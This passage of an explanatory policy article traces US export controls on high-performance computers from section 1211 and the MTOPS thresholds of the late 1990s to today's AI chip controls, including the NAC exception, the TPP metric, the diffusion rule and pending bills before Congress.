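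The State Department argued the opposite in 2002, saying that clustering had made effective control impossible. The two departments may have been thinking of different kinds of computation. Clusters do well on problems that divide into nearly independent pieces and badly on those that require processors to exchange data constantly, so a single MTOPS figure was a poor guide to what a buyer would gain.

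In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the license threshold to 85,000 MTOPS, above the 70,000 GAO had reported a month before, and expressly cited clusters of personal computers. Five days before the notices ended, GAO's Susan Westin criticized the decision at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). According to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*, she testified that the administration had neither covered all the militarily significant uses at the new level nor assessed their effect on security.

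### The military questions left unanswered

In his July 1999 report, Clinton acknowledged that the armed forces used computers of every speed in virtually all military applications, and that no performance level was low enough to exclude significant ones. Designers of strike aircraft and submarine-detecting sensors, for example, used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which the new notification threshold would exempt. The report discussed how much the American military depended on a healthy computer industry, but did not assess what machines of that speed would do for China or Russia. Defense and Commerce told GAO that the military's dependence on the industry was the most serious security issue. GAO replied that the law required the report to address other countries' military uses.

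Some of the missing analysis already existed. The Energy Department had finished a study in June 1998 on how Tier 3 countries could use fast computers in their nuclear programs. It concluded that China's program had the most to gain, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had data from their tests in May. Clinton's report did not cite the study, although the findings concerned many of the computers he was about to exempt.

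The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications. The Stanford researchers had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 used machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that Clinton was freeing from licensing. Defense officials told GAO that they had taken their material from the Stanford study because they lacked the resources to do their own review. They said they had chosen three of the study's ten categories.

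George W. Bush's first increase had the weakest justification. His December 2001 report justified a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys made such a machine. A market research firm had no record of any shipments in the first quarter. Commerce had relied on a letter from an industry coalition and on companies' websites. Several manufacturers said in 2002 that they saw no market for such powerful servers, whereas the 1999 forecasts had concerned machines that companies were about to sell in large numbers.

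The United States also made this increase without first getting agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated their export controls. State Department officials told GAO that this might make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

GAO was right that presidents repeatedly failed to supply what section 1211(d) required, so Congress had to judge each increase without knowing which countries would gain which military capabilities. Congress had a waiting period in which to object, but it never blocked an increase. The incomplete reports do not prove that the thresholds were too high, because a full report might have led to the same numbers.

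### A new way to measure speed

By 2006 officials had given up on MTOPS. Besides inflating some scores, by as much as a factor of two, the old formula did not distinguish cheap machines from the specialized ones that mattered most for security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). Many of the latter used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

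APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate, which is the number of operations it completes per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

An ordinary processor that runs at 2.5 gigahertz and completes four operations per cycle has an R of 10 billion operations per second, or 0.01 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.003 WT. The new Tier 3 threshold required a license above 0.75 WT, so a company could ship a computer with up to 250 of these processors without one. A vector processor with the same peak rate would count for 0.009 WT, which would lower the limit to 83. Exporters did not add up processors connected only by a local area network, so the threshold did not cover a cluster that a buyer assembled from ordinary office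 computers.

The bureau expected the change to reduce license applications for these computers by about 90 percent over the next six months, which meant only six fewer applications. GAO objected again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Commerce had licensed 29 computers since 2002 under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no license. The Defense Department replied that military applications were too numerous and changed too quickly to list in full. This is a reasonable objection to the statute, but the administration had not asked Congress to change it.

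### Is section 1211 still law?

Bills introduced in 2001 would have repealed the computer provisions, but none became law. In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 to 207. The executive branch continued to act as though section 1211 bound it, sending Congress further reports in 2011 and 2016. On 29 June 2017 President Donald Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce. His memorandum still referred to "prior notification for exports to Computer Tier 3 countries", although no exporter had needed to file such a notice for sixteen years.

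The official edition of the Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in September 2024 prints sections 1211 to 1215 in full, with their amendments and no repeal. They appear as a note beneath section 4604 of Title 50, which is marked as repealed. Section 4604 contained a part of the Export Administration Act of 1979 that Congress repealed in August 2018. This placement may explain the belief that Congress also repealed section 1211, but section 1211 belongs to the 1997 defense act, and the placement did not make it part of the 1979 act.

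A more recent copy, PolicyRisk's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, still included the text in April 2026. That copy does not reflect Public Law 119-60, the defense act for fiscal year 2026, so it would not show a repeal in that act. Unless that act repealed it, the law appears to be still in force but with almost no practical effect. The text still names the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which no longer exists, and still gives 2,000 MTOPS as the starting level, which a modern phone would exceed. That level no longer applies because presidents have repeatedly used their power under the law to replace it.

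The rest of the Tier 3 system outlasted the notices. In 2004, BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* still required exporters to report shipments above 190,000 MTOPS. The 2006 rule converted that level to 0.75 WT and kept the reporting requirement, the country tiers and the requirement that license applicants submit a security plan signed by the buyer.

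The statute also still requires a report to Congress and a 60-day wait before the notification threshold can rise. Since 2001, this requirement has in practice governed the license threshold too, because if Commerce raised the license threshold alone, exporters would again have to file notices for computers between the two thresholds.

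## Is the law a precedent for controls on AI chips?

BIS writes the current American controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not Section 1211. The controls began in October 2022 with restrictions on selling China chips used to train large AI models. A year later BIS added a procedure much like the one from 1997, and by December 2026 Congress was again preparing to put controls on computing into the annual defense bill.

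### Notice before a chip sale

BIS (2023) created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) when it revised the 2022 controls. A company can use it to ship certain chips to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, chiefly China, without a license if it first notifies BIS and allows 25 days for a review. The exception covers data-center chips just below the main control limit and some faster chips made for other purposes, such as gaming.

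To sell such chips to a bank in Shanghai, according to BIS's *License exceptions*, the seller fills in an ordinary export license application and enters "NAC" in the box for special purposes, much as exporters in 1998 marked "Other" on the license form. The seller may name only one end user, and no distributor may be a party to the notice. The 1998 rule also required the final user's name, which sellers working through distributors often could not supply.

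| | Section 1211, as applied in 1998 | NAC |
|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Speed of the whole computer, in MTOPS | Performance of each chip, and performance for its area |
| Which buyers | Those in about 50 Tier 3 countries | Those in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Who decides | Any of five agencies can object | BIS |
| Length of review | 10 days | 25 days |
| If nobody objects | The sale is authorized | The exporter still needs an authorization number |
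| Who can change the threshold | The president, after a report to Congress and a wait | BIS, by issuing a rule |

Before the chips leave, the exporter enters an authorization number from BIS in its customs filing. In 1998, exporters had no such confirmation and knew only that no one had objected.

The last row of the table matters more. BIS can move its thresholds in either direction without reporting to Congress. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, BIS defended acting fast, replying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Section 1211's waiting period had the opposite purpose, since it slowed presidents who wanted to relax a control.

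BIS was still publishing instructions for NAC in August 2026. A November 2026 rule abolished several license exceptions, but *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, does not list NAC among them. NAC therefore probably still operates for the same destinations.

### Total processing performance

The measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

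TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula has a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H20, a data-center chip, can do 74 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same (2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368).

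Under the old CTP formula, switching a chip from 16-bit to 8-bit operations at twice the speed would have raised its score by two-thirds. Under TPP, the score would stay the same. APP, which replaced CTP in 2006, would be useless for AI chips because it ignores numbers shorter than 64 bits, and AI systems mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China. The main band for NAC runs from 2,400 up to 4,800, with further limits based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS published these numbers, and its TPP is 32 points below the band. Exporters in 1998 also stayed under the threshold by offering customers a computer below 2,000 MTOPS. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license anyway, and in July it said it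 would grant the licenses.

TPP also leaves out memory, and memory speed matters a lot when running a trained model. Nvidia's H20 has faster memory than its H100, although the H100's TPP is more than six times as high. Like MTOPS, TPP is a poor guide to what some buyers gain from a chip.

### Country tiers again

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into groups, as the 1996 rules had. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the most powerful chips would need a license for every destination, while somewhat weaker chips would need one only for certain groups of countries of concern. Exceptions eased the requirement for favored buyers. According to Gayed, a small group of allies had unrestricted access, more than 120 countries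 had national caps on computing power, and China and other embargoed countries had no access. India and Israel, which had been in Tier 3 with China in 1996, were now in the middle group.

The 1996 tiers limited the speed of each computer but not the number sold. South Korea, in Tier 2, could have bought any quantity of 9,000 MTOPS machines without a license. A national cap deals with clustering much better, because a thousand weak chips use up the allowance just as a smaller number of strong ones would. But it also requires someone to count the chips in more than 120 countries, many of them friendly and unlikely to welcome the monitoring.

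Nobody found out whether that was workable, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in the new rule BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers there with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, which Gayed says happens monthly. These reports resemble those that exporters sent Commerce after shipping a computer in 1998, and they give officials no chance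 to stop a sale.

The newer rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Since 2023 BIS has applied its strictest licensing policy to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. In mid-2026 it issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. A test based on headquarters catches an openly Chinese company buying in Singapore, but it would not have caught the Sun server that went to Changsha through a Hong Kong reseller.

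### Using a computer from a distance

In 1999, Stephen Bryen warned that a Chinese weapons institute could use a toy factory's computer over a network. Remote computing is a much bigger business now, and Chinese companies can rent time on American chips in a third country without importing any. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

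The November 2026 rule narrows that position. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers count together if they are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting the work between buildings. The 2006 computer rule, by contrast, excluded processors joined only by a local area network.

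Like the computer rules of 1996, the new control depends on what the exporter knows about its customer. But its origin is unlike anything in section 1211. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment afterwards.

### Did the drafters copy section 1211?

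In its introduction to the 2023 rule, BIS explains the changes as a response to comments on the 2022 controls and an effort to make them more effective and less burdensome, and does not mention section 1211. The similarity between NAC and the older procedure could come from the bureau's usual practice. BIS runs both through its license application system, and it has required advance notice under other exceptions too, including one for farm exports to Cuba. Unless someone who worked on the rule says otherwise, the 1997 law is best treated as an earlier trial of the same method. Its record is useful for that reason, but the similarity does not show that anyone at BIS consulted it.

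### Congress and the defense bill

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The chip's TPP is more than three times the level at which licensing starts. Congress had no waiting period in which to respond, whereas section 1211 would have given it one for a higher notification threshold. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the US government now considers H200 sales case by case, though Nvidia has stopped making them.

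According to Faisal's summary, the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. This is closer to the way Congress reviews arms sales than to section 1211, under which lawmakers learned of changes in the threshold but never of individual buyers. The difference could be important because Congress let every threshold increase through, and a named Chinese customer is easier to object to than a higher MTOPS limit.

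A second bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses illegal diversion, the problem that section 1213 tried to solve with inspectors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had diverted them. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and electronic checks of a chip's location.

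Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrive. This is a fair point about audits, and the experience of 1998 shows another weakness, since China refused most visits and allowed the rest only on its own terms. An electronic location check does not require permission for a visit. If it works, it could also cover every chip, whereas Commerce's agents never managed to check every computer, even with only a few hundred a year. But it establishes only a chip's location. Someone else may be using a correctly located chip over a network, and officials would be no better able to see its calculations than the inspectors were.

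By July 2026, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) was reporting a move to add these two bills and a third, the MATCH Act, to the defense authorization act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. Faisal calls this the last approval the plan needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill.

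As in 1997, a story about diverted machines broke while the bill was pending. Members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the first week of December about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of it. But he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

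### Does the MTOPS experience predict failure?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects controls on AI chips to end the way the MTOPS controls did, with stronger Chinese competitors. In a 2026 article for the center, he argues that the MTOPS controls failed because buyers could combine weaker chips that needed no license, and because chips improved so steadily that officials had to keep revising the threshold. He adds that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by production. He says controls on machine tools, satellites, encryption and drones had similar results, and concedes only a few successes, such as controls on designs for parts of military jet engines.

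Lewis is right about the first two problems, as the 70,000 MTOPS clusters and the repeated threshold increases show. His third claim, that restrictions build up a competitor, is harder to accept on this evidence. The MTOPS thresholds rose almost a hundredfold between 1998 and 2002, so they restricted very little for most of the time that China's chip industry was growing. China also had plenty of other reasons to want its own chip industry. The much tighter controls since 2022 are a better test of the claim, and Lewis may turn out to be right about those.

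One reply to him is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. But American companies dominated supply in the 1990s too, and control was still difficult because they were free to sell the parts for a fast computer.

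The stronger form of this reply is therefore that Washington now controls the chips and much of the equipment for making them. The MATCH Act would go further, requiring firms such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China and giving allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Faisal reports that ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so cooperating would be expensive for the company. Resale is a separate weakness, because Nvidia sells millions of data-center chips, far more than the Stanford researchers thought could be tracked. However, the largest AI systems are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place and enough power to run them.

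Another reply is that clustering works less well for AI. The processors that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them waiting. Clusters in 2000 did badly on this sort of problem. The 2022 controls relied partly on the need for fast links, since they applied only to chips with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion in 2023. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had to work hard to reduce the traffic between chips, but the model was competitive with leading American ones. So the need for fast links makes it harder to combine restricted chips but doesn't prevent it. It is probably a bigger obstacle to clusters of ordinary desktops, which were the main worry in 2000.

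The last reply is that delay is worth having even if China catches up. Lewis grants that controls can make an opponent's programs more expensive and less capable, but he does not think the effect is large enough to give the United States an advantage or to outweigh the harm to its companies. The comparison with the 1990s is weakest on this point, because nuclear weapons designers needed test data more than fast computers. Computing power is one of the main inputs to training AI models, and a shortage limits both the size of the models and the number of experiments a company can run. A delay of a year or two should therefore hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Chelyabinsk-70. Whether that is worth the lost sales depends on what the United States does with the time, and the history of MTOPS is no guide to that.

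### Fixed thresholds for AI models

Some newer rules set thresholds for AI models instead of chips, and these thresholds can also become outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The diffusion rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

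*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed the American one, with the number of new models above each threshold growing every year. It also projected that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

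A moving threshold would have spared Commerce much of the trouble of 1999, when exporters began to need to file notices for ordinary desktops. It suits a rule about whoever is ahead much better than a rule about a particular danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a hundred other models can do the same. Likewise, a 5,000 MTOPS computer was just as useful for designing strike aircraft after the notification threshold had risen to 6,500.
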